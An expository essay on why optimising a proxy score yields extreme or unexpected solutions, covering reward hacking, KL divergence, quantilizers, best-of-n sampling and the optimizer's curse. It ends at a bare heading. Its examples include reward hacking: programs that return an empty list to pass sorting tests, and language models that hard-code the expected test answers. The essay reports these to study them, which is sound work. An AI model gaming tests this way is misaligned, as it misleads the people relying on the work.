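# What makes an optimised solution extreme or unexpected to its designers

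## Optimising a score in place of a goal

Much of machine learning is optimisation, in which a procedure adjusts a system in small steps to raise a numerical score. The score usually stands in for something harder to compute. A company with a recommender system may care about its users' well-being, but engineers can't measure that from server logs, so they count clicks or minutes watched, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt note in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Optimisation of this kind sometimes produces solutions that the engineers describe as extreme or unexpected. People often use the two words as if they meant the same thing, and often don't say what they are comparing the solution with.

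The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it, and the proxy is the score they optimise in its place. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), designers of language models need proxies because people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because properties such as truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. In the coding set-up of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), training rewards a model for passing one set of tests, while a second, "gold" set, not used in training, measures whether the program does its job. The true objective and the proxy can also differ when someone uses a finished system. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the user's intention as the true objective and the typed prompt as the proxy, since the prompt leaves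 out whatever the user took for granted or had already ruled out.

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy score without achieving the true objective. An old example involves GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by mutating their code and favouring the variants that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The repaired program is an exploit because it takes advantage of a flaw, or loophole, in the tests.

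### Policies, and how far they move

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, without showing it the right action. The system acts, a reward function returns a number, and the learning procedure makes whatever led to a high number more likely. Training changes the policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose its actions or outputs. A simulated car's policy turns the positions and speeds of nearby cars into an acceleration, while a language model's policy turns a prompt into probabilities over possible replies. Both are usually neural networks, and a larger policy is one with more adjustable numbers.

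Many language models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone puzzled by an answer can read this reasoning too, though training can change the reasoning as well as the answer.

To call a policy unusual, one needs another policy to hold it against: the reference policy. In traffic this might be a model of ordinary human driving. For a language model, engineers commonly take the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) puts a number on how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over what the new policy does, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

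$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Suppose that a car on a motorway on-ramp can do only two things, merge or stop for good. Under the reference policy it stops 1% of the time. After training it stops 90% of the time. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 4.05 - 0.23 = 3.82$$

in units called nats, which go with natural logarithms. Had the trained car stopped only 2% of the time, it would still have doubled the frequency of a rare act, but the divergence would be about 0.004, because the car goes on merging 98 times in 100 and the average hardly notices the rest. Direction matters too. Swap the two policies in the first calculation and the result is 2.22. If the reference policy gives an outcome no probability at all and the new policy gives it some, the divergence is infinite.

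Engineers who train chatbots on human preferences subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examines this practice. The formula does not take into account whether the movement was an improvement, so the answer would still be 3.82 if stopping had been the best thing the car could do.

### The cars that stopped on the ramp

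The two-outcome car simplifies behaviour that occurred in a traffic simulation. On a stretch of motorway with an on-ramp, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as possible and slowing down when the car in front gets too close. A reinforcement-learning policy controls a few others, which have to join from the ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the reward is average speed.

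Average speed is a natural substitute for commute time in a traffic merge task. Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, report it as the metric for merge tasks of this type, and Laidlaw and colleagues confirm that higher speeds go with shorter commutes under human-like driving. Pan and colleagues deliberately made this substitution to see how policies of different sizes would respond. Small policies merged and slowed the main road slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there. Average speed rose because the cars on the main road, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars. But the average commute got longer because the cars on the ramp stayed stopped.

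An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a steady stream of traffic keeps 20 cars on a one-kilometre stretch while 2 more wait to join. If the two push in immediately, all 22 slow to 10 metres per second and each trip takes 100 seconds. If the two stop instead, the other 20 continue at 15 metres per second, and the average speed of all 22 cars, counting the two stopped cars as zero, is 13.6 metres per second, which raises the proxy by more than a third.

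If the two cars wait four minutes for a gap, then join without slowing anyone and cover their kilometre at 15 metres per second, the mean trip for all 22 cars is about 88 seconds, which is better than merging at once. With a ten-minute wait, the mean is 121 seconds. The break-even point is just past six minutes, and if a car never moves again, the mean grows without limit. The average speed stays at 13.6 metres per second throughout the wait, so this proxy does not show when waiting has become worse than merging at once.

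### Extreme, unexpected, bad

Stopping on the ramp was extreme compared with human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that people "hardly ever stop indefinitely on on-ramps". It was also extreme on the scale of possible speeds, since zero is as low as a car can go without reversing. But stationary cars are common on some ramps. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Ramp Metering*, a primer for road agencies, describes traffic lights that hold cars on the ramp and release them one or two at a time to keep the main road flowing. Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Minneapolis–Saint Paul each have more than 300 of them. At a metered ramp in the rush hour, a stopped car would seem odd only if it stayed unusually long.

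In the merge tasks of Vinitsky and colleagues, human-model driving averaged 7.4 metres per second and the fastest trained policies averaged 17.3. The trained policies were more than twice as fast, but their speed was only about 62 kilometres an hour, which is not fast for an empty motorway.

Climate scientists have long dealt with this because the public wants to know whether a given heat wave was extreme. The IPCC's *Working Group I*, which covers physical science for the UN climate panel, used "extreme" for the least likely events in a distribution of weather and noted that a heat wave in one region may be normal in another. A later definition, which Carbon Brief (2021) quotes, includes this comparison by describing an extreme weather event as one "that is rare at a particular place and ...".

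Whether the parked cars were unexpected depends on the observer. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as the experimenter's subjective experience of observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations. Pan and colleagues had deliberately built a flawed reward, so a failure of some kind can hardly have surprised them. A designer who pictured only normal driving when choosing average speed would have had no reason to think of parked cars, but a traffic engineer might well have. Chicago had ramp meters in the 1960s, and the Federal Highway Administration reports that travel times generally fall with ramp metering, even counting the queue on the ramp. Someone who knew that could have guessed that the policy would hold cars on the ramp, though perhaps not that it would in effect keep the light red permanently.

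The same split can occur within a single experiment. Lehman and colleagues describe an agent that evolved to play the Atari game Q\*bert and exploited two bugs for points. One was a known bug. The game's original developers had not known about the other, although they had worked on a different version. Such cases are hard to judge fairly afterwards, because people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened.

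Whether the solution was bad is the easiest of the three questions to settle here, because a simulator can compute the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues defined the true reward as the negative of total commute time. The human-like reference policy scored −2.28 thousand and the policy that optimised average speed scored −57.38 thousand, a penalty about 25 times as large. They also trained a policy directly on the true reward, which designers outside a simulator usually cannot do, and it scored −0.93 thousand. Better driving than the human kind was therefore possible, and a rule against every departure from human driving would have blocked it along with the parked cars.

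One answer does not determine the others, as ramp meters show. Everyone knows in advance that the meters will hold cars back, and the effect is good on the whole. When Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT) switched its meters off for a trial, freeway travel times rose by 22% and crashes by 26%, according to its *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*. Metering also has foreseen drawbacks, and MnDOT lists extra delay and emissions at the ramps among them. The department's newer control system still holds cars back, but prevents extreme waits by capping them at four minutes on local ramps and two on ramps between freeways.

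Bad solutions that engineers foresee are now routine in software. Language models sometimes write programs that contain the expected test answers instead of a general method, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites this as a familiar example of reward hacking. These programs are useless, but they won't surprise an engineer who has seen many of them.

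A good solution can also surprise its designers. One team whose work appears in the collection by Lehman and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits to fall back on if it was damaged. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed the search would find no gait with zero foot contact, but it found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This solution was extreme on the team's own scale, and it did what they had asked for.

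A second robot from the same collection had two wheels and had to drive towards a light. The experimenters expected a textbook design, in which the robot steers smoothly at the lamp. Evolution often produced robots that spun their way there instead, and the spinning proved more robust to differences in hardware. Spinning looked bizarre to the experimenters, but spinning designs took up a very large part of the space that the search could reach. The textbook solution was much rarer in that space because it needed a delicate balance, and it occupied only a tiny part.

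A surprising solution can also be terrible. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and got near-perfect scores suspiciously early. The evolved controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, so the controllers got a perfect score.

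The claim to test is that both words are relational. "Extreme" needs a scale or a reference distribution, and "unexpected" needs somebody's model of what was likely to happen. Even a solution that seems extreme whatever one compares it with can depend on a scale. Physicists once used an evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it returned all of the atoms stacked on a single point. The scale here is the distance between atoms, and the solution sits at the end of it. The comparison goes unmentioned because every physicist would make the same one. Whether a relational word applies can still have a definite answer, provided that people agree on what to compare with.

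A solution is easier to compare with an earlier model's behaviour than with its designers' expectations. Engineers can keep a copy of a language model from before reinforcement learning and compute the probability it assigns to any reply, but few designers write down beforehand which solutions they have thought of.

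## Three meanings of an extreme solution

Calling a solution extreme can mean that its score is extreme, that it is at the edge of what is possible, or that it is rare. Exact definitions of these three meanings use the set of feasible solutions (those the task's rules allow), a proxy score $S(x)$ for each solution $x$, and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that gives each solution a probability.

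A solution has an extreme score if $S(x)$ is at or near the highest value that any feasible solution reaches. It lies at the edge if some arbitrarily small change would make it infeasible, as when one of its variables is at a limit. It is rare if the reference policy assigns low probability to it or to some class of solutions that it belongs to. The definition must allow for classes because every long text is improbable. An ordinary 100-word reply would have a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ if each word had a probability of one half given the words before it.

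Optimisers look for extreme scores by design. What needs explaining is why edges and rarity so often come along too.

### Corner solutions

In a linear programme, the score and all the limits are weighted sums of the variables. Suppose that a video site fills a page with $x$ short clips and $y$ documentaries. The page has 10 slots. The staff have 16 hours for checking, and a clip takes them two hours while a documentary takes one. Each clip adds 3 minutes to the average visit and each documentary adds 2. The problem is then

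$$\text{maximise } 3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 10,\quad 2x + y \le 16,\quad x, y \ge 0.$$

The feasible pages form a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (8, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 10), where the scores are 0, 24, 26 and 20. The best page has six clips and four documentaries.

No point inside the figure can have the highest score, because adding a little of either kind of video would raise the score. Along a side of the figure, the score changes at a constant rate, so it either stays level or keeps rising in one direction until the side ends. Some corner therefore always scores at least as high as every other point. The same holds with thousands of variables, as long as the limits keep each one within a finite range.

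A page split six and four doesn't look extreme. If documentaries slowly lose their appeal, the best page stays the same as long as each documentary is worth more than 1.5 minutes. Just below 1.5, it jumps to eight clips, no documentaries and two empty slots, without passing through the mixes in between.

### Omitted attributes

The score in this example includes everything on the page. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

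The claim needs the word "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the claim is likely to hold when optimisation pushes the scored variables to unusual values, but may not when they only have to reach plausible ones. A variable with no connection to the score can also stay where it is. For example, changing the colour of a site's logo would not help to maximise viewing time. The risk of an extreme value arises when an omitted variable competes with a scored one for the same resource.

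*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition. It represents a state of the world as a list of attributes, each with a minimum value. The true objective is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute. The function that limits what is feasible also rises strictly with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. The proxy rises strictly with the attributes it includes but omits at least one.

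If optimisation of such a proxy settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The optimiser could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the optimum.

An invented video site illustrates the process. The site divides 12 units of effort among viewing time $v$, quality $q$ and user well-being $w$, none of which can be negative. The true objective is $\sqrt{v} + \sqrt{q} + \sqrt{w}$, so each further unit of an attribute adds less than the last. The proxy is $\sqrt{v} + \sqrt{q}$. The site starts with most of its effort on well-being, and the optimiser moves that effort in equal parts to viewing time and quality.

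| $v$ | $q$ | $w$ | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The proxy and the true objective rise together for the first three-fifths of the way. The optimiser then passes the best state and continues until well-being is zero and the site is worse off than at the start.

Hitting the minimum need not be a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may not even be suboptimal. The damage depends on how low the minimum is. Their second theorem concerns problems in which, for any level of the true objective, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. In these problems, and only these, optimising any incomplete proxy ends below any given level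 of the true objective, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. With natural logarithms in place of the square roots in the example, and a minimum well-being of 0.01, the true objective falls from 2.30 to −1.02. Each further tenfold cut in the minimum lowers the final value by about another 2.3.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the constraint rises with each attribute. In the paper's example, a recommender system has four attributes whose squares may add up to at most 100, and the proxy leaves out content diversity and community well-being. If diversity could go negative, the optimiser would still stop at zero, because a negative amount has a positive square and also counts towards the limit of 100. The constraint would no longer always rise with diversity, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

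One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. In the three-attribute example, this prevents the harm but also any benefit, because with well-being fixed at 10 the site has already split the other two units in the best way. Another remedy is to let people revise the proxy over time. Under further assumptions this guarantees improvement, but people have to know which attributes matter most at each stage, and the system must not change the world faster than they can react.

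### Optimisation in bits

None of this gives a number for how unusual a solution is. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one. It requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a baseline that gives them probabilities. Take every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, add up their probabilities under the baseline, and express the total in powers of one half. With the proxy score as the ordering and the reference policy as the baseline,

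$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 P_{X \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(S(X) \ge S(x)\big).$$

An outcome that just makes the top half gets 1 bit, one that just makes the top thousandth gets about 10, and one that just makes the top millionth gets about 20. The number of bits depends on how rare it is to score at least that high. The probability of the particular outcome $x$ matters only as part of the total probability of such scores.

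One early reader of the essay objected that the formula leaves out the number of trials. That number is explicit in best-of-$n$ sampling, where engineers draw $n$ replies from a language model, score them all and keep the best, with no retraining. With $n = 1000$, a fresh reply from the same model has on average a 1 in 1,001 chance of beating the winner, which corresponds to 9.97 bits.

The KL divergence between the winner's distribution and the reference gives a smaller figure. Suppose that no two replies tie and that each single reply is very improbable. Replace every reply by its percentile $u$, the fraction of the reference distribution that scores below it. Under the reference policy, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ replies falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Then

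$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln u\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 1000$ this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits. A draw from the top thousandth would have a divergence of exactly $\ln 1000$ nats, or 9.97 bits. The best of 1,000 has a lower divergence because it is less concentrated. In about 37% of runs, none of the 1,000 replies is in the top thousandth.

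*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this formula to place its experiments on a scale, with $n = 1000$ at about 6 nats and $n = 60{,}000$ at about 10. Many papers treated the formula as an equality, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, scoring 1 and 0. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ returns the better output nearly every time. Because that output already had a probability of one half, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.91 at $n = 1000$.

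The formula is much more reliable for long replies. Beirami and colleagues show that if no reply has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n = 1000$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, the error is at most 0.002 nats.

Even an exact KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ did. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the score, and those changes also increase the divergence.

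### Quantilizers

A designer may want high scores without choosing very rare actions. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a reference distribution over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and picks at random from what is left.

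Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact rule. An action above the cut-off gets probability $Q(a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/q$. An action at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than that, and actions below it get none. So no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the cost of whatever the proxy leaves out. Then

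$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

Choosing an action from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the reference, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the worst case, in which all of the error is in the best-scoring options. The bound is tight in that case. Suppose the reference policy has an average cost of 1, all of it from the top-scoring 1% of actions, which cost 100 each. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ then has an expected cost of 100, and one with $q = 0.1$ has an expected cost of 10. A maximiser might instead pick a single action with a reference probability of one in a million. That action could cost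 a million without raising the reference average above 1, so a low average cost under the reference policy is weak evidence about actions that the policy almost never takes.

The guarantee depends on a trustworthy reference distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where one would come from. They also worry that a designer who keeps lowering $q$ may see better and better results until a sudden failure. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The factor of $1/q$ compounds with each choice, so over ten separate choices with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the reference distribution.

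The bound also requires the cost to be non-negative. If the proxy leaves out unlimited benefits as well as harms, a huge benefit in one action can cancel a huge harm in another, so a low average cost under the reference does not rule out huge harms. Carey proves that in that case only pure imitation of the reference keeps a guarantee.

Carey's experiments gave mixed results. In three simulated tasks, an agent that maximised the proxy gamed it every time, and the quantilizers did better than that agent. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat imitation in a task where people had controlled a hopping robot. The proxy in that task was how far the robot leaned forward, and the true objective was how long and how far it travelled. In a driving task and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although pinball was the only one of the three tasks in which the theory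 offered a guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the rule in the proof.

### When the meanings disagree

Suppose a language model writes a correct sorting program in which every variable is named after a river. Before training, the model might have done this once in a million attempts, so the program is rare. But if half of the programs the model wrote before training pass just as many tests, this one scores only 1 bit on Yudkowsky's measure.

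The opposite happens when someone asks a model for 7 times 8 and the grader gives full marks for 56. Nearly every reply gets the highest possible score. The two-output model of Beirami and colleagues is a milder case, because half of all outputs share the top score.

The highest-scoring solution also doesn't have to be at the edge of the possible range. If a heater can bring a room to any temperature between 10 and 30 degrees and comfort peaks at 20, the best setting is in the middle. That setting could still be rare if the tenants have always kept the room at 17.

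Whether a solution is at an edge can also depend on how it is described. The best state of the three-attribute video site puts four units on each attribute. It is at the limit of the budget when described by amounts, because it uses all 12 units, but at the exact centre when described by shares, because each attribute receives one third. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows was at the end of its designers' scale because they measured contact by the feet. If they had measured contact by any part of the leg, it might have been unremarkable.

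A policy can also be extreme in the geometric sense even when the reply it gives is ordinary. A policy over possible replies assigns each one a probability. These probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the policy's expected score is their sum weighted by the replies' scores, so finding the best policy is a linear programme. Some optimal policy therefore gives a single reply with certainty, which makes it a corner of the space of policies.

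A penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ moves the optimum into the interior of the set of possible policies. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and reply $x$ has score $S(x)$, the best policy gives $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{S(x)/\beta}$, a standard result that Beirami and colleagues quote. Every reply that was possible before therefore remains possible. For example, if there are two equally likely replies that score 0 and 1, and $\beta = 0.5$, the better one gets 88% of the probability.

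Rarity depends just as much on the choice of reference. If a crossword clue has one correct eight-letter answer, finding it takes 37.6 bits measured against random strings of eight letters, but only 10 bits measured against a uniform random choice from 1,000 common eight-letter words that include it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point that people give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which compares several such measures, makes the choice of reference explicit by including a default distribution in the set-up. This distribution can represent what would happen if nobody acted, or if somebody took a default action.

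Engineers who train a language model over many weeks face this choice in practice because they have a saved copy from every stage. Suppose a trick for passing tests appears in one in 1,000 programs written by the original model and in half of those written by last week's copy. The trick's rarity is then about 10 bits relative to the original model but only 1 bit relative to last week's copy.

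## The optimizer's curse and disappointment from selection alone

When engineers keep the best-scoring of 1,000 replies, the winner is usually worse than its score suggests, even if no reply exploits a flaw in the scoring. If the scores contain random error, picking the highest one favours replies that scored too high by chance. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and a client takes the one that looks best. They proved that it occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

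### The theorem

Suppose that $n$ options have true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ and that analysts produce estimates $V_1, \dots, V_n$. Whatever the true values are, each $V_i$ has mean $\mu_i$. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}] \ge 0.$$

The left-hand side is the expected disappointment. The proof, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, presents it, compares the chosen option with the option $b$ that is truly best:

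$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first step holds because no true value exceeds $\mu_b$, and the second because no estimate exceeds $V_{i^*}$. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so $V_b - \mu_b$ averages zero, and the left-hand side averages at least zero. It averages more than zero if another option has any chance of getting a higher estimate than the best one. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large.

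### How much disappointment to expect

Smith and Winkler start with three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest estimate means taking the largest of three draws, which averages 0.85, so the client should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. For $n$ such options the figure is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] = \int v \, n F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\,dv,$$

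where $f$ is the density of a single estimate and $F(v)$ is the chance that it falls below $v$.

| Options of equal true value | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal value, because their estimates then differ only by their errors. When Smith and Winkler spaced the true values of three options one standard deviation apart, the best option had the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment was 0.54. Their paper originally gave 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised most of the figures for separated options. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07, rather than the zero originally reported.

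Errors that the options share do less harm. Suppose two options have equal value, each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, and we pick the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three-quarters of the time, so the expected disappointment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The expected disappointment falls to zero if the two errors are always the same and rises to 1 if they are always opposite. Similarly, a grader's leniency towards a question doesn't affect which answer wins, because it raises every answer's score equally.

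### Shrinking the estimates

A post on a statistics blog, also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision a bad one. This is right if the analysts know equally much about every option, because the highest estimate is then still the best bet. It can fail if some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* invented an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine had large random errors, and the highest was 60. Each of those nine boxes held 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest label would have yielded five fewer coins than choosing the accurately labelled one.

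Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what the analysts believed about the options before estimating them. Suppose that true values vary around a prior mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, that estimates have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that both distributions are normal. Given an estimate $V$, Bayes' rule makes the density of the true value $\mu$ proportional to

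$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{(V-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where $(\mu - m)/\tau^2 = (V-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Solving for $\mu$ gives the corrected estimate

$$\hat\mu = m + w\,(V - m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The correction shrinks each estimate towards the prior mean, and it shrinks noisier estimates more. Suppose a company compares versions of a chatbot whose true quality has averaged 60 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Version A scores 70 on a short test with an error of 4 points, so its weight is $w = 9/25 = 0.36$ and its corrected estimate is 63.6. Version B scores 67 on a longer test with an error of 2 points, so its weight is $9/13 = 0.69$ and its corrected estimate is 64.8. The company should therefore prefer B.

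If the prior is right, this correction removes the expected disappointment completely. Each $\hat\mu_i$ is the average true value of option $i$ given everything the analysts have seen, including all the estimates. They choose using only that information, so their choice can't make the winner's corrected estimate too high on average. Unbiasedness alone doesn't prevent the disappointment, because it concerns the average over all the estimates an option might have received, whereas the winner is an option that received a high one.

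The correction requires a prior mean, a prior spread and the size of the errors. We can sometimes estimate these from the data. For example, if the raw scores of many chatbot versions have a variance of 25 and the test's errors account for 16, the other 9 must come from real differences in quality. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) describes how to estimate the amount of shrinkage from a large collection of similar past studies.

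Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where these distributions would come from. A prior is itself a model and can be wrong. If true quality varied by 1 point instead of 3, version A's score of 70 would imply a true quality of only 60.6. A company that corrected its estimate to 63.6 would still be disappointed by 3 points on average.

He proposes setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option that would still reach it under the largest error. If the company needs 62 points, version A can lose 8 points, which is 2 times its typical error, and B can lose 5, which is 2.5 times its typical error, so B is more robust. If the company needs 65, A can lose 1.25 times its typical error and B can lose 1 times its own, so A is more robust. This method needs no prior, but the choice depends on where the company sets the minimum. Using the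 raw scores doesn't avoid the problem either, because it is equivalent to letting $\tau$ go to infinity, which treats every level of quality as equally plausible. Even a rough prior is usually better.

### A shortfall that designers can predict

Smith and Winkler use the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between the outcome and the estimate, but anyone who knows the number of options and the size of the errors can predict its average. With ten options of equal value and symmetric, independent errors, the winner's estimate is too high unless all ten errors are negative, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. A designer who corrects for selection has no reason to be surprised when the winner falls short of its score, unless the shortfall is much larger than the correction. That would mean the designer was wrong about the errors or about how many options the search had tried.

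The same arithmetic applies when the score is a proxy. Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the mildest version, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true objective plus an independent error. Selecting for a high proxy score therefore also selects for a high error. Suppose that both parts are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 replies then has a proxy score that is on average $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} = 4.58$ above the mean. Half of that difference, 2.29, is true quality, and the other half is error.

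What designers can do about the error depends on its source. If a short test overrated the winning chatbot, a fresh test gives an unbiased estimate of its performance, because the new errors played no part in the choice. But a reward model (a network trained to predict how people would rate a reply) that overrates long replies will overrate the same reply again. To detect that error, designers need human judgement, a measurement of the true objective or a scorer with different faults.

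### Light and heavy tails

Normally distributed errors rarely get very large. An error $X$ has a heavy tail if $P(X > x)$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, so that $e^{tx}P(X > x)$ goes to infinity with $x$ for every $t > 0$. Otherwise, its tail is light. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws, for which $P(X > x)$ shrinks like $x^{-\alpha}$, are heavy-tailed.

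The largest error grows faster with the number of options when the errors have heavier tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers tails that fall like $e^{-x^\theta}$, for which the expected maximum grows roughly like $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 1,000 options to a million doubles $\ln n$, which multiplies the maximum by about 1.4 if $\theta = 2$, as for normal errors, and by 4 if $\theta = 1/2$. For a power law with $\alpha = 3$, the same increase in options multiplies the maximum by 10.

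The error's tail also determines how strongly a high score indicates quality. Suppose half of all replies are correct and worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and a grader adds an independent error with density $p$. At a score of $s$, the odds that the reply is correct are $p(s-1)/p(s)$. The table compares a standard normal error, a Laplace error (a two-sided exponential, with scale 1) and a Student-t error with three degrees of freedom, whose tail follows a power law.

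| Score | Correct, normal error | Correct, Laplace error | Correct, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

With heavy-tailed errors, a moderately high score is good evidence that a reply is correct, but a score of 100 is almost no evidence, because a huge error could have produced it nearly as easily for a wrong reply as for a correct one. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that this pattern holds generally if the true objective is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ sampling approaches the highest possible true value under normal error, plateaus under Laplace error, and ends up no better than a random pick under power-law error.

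### Weak, strong and benign cases

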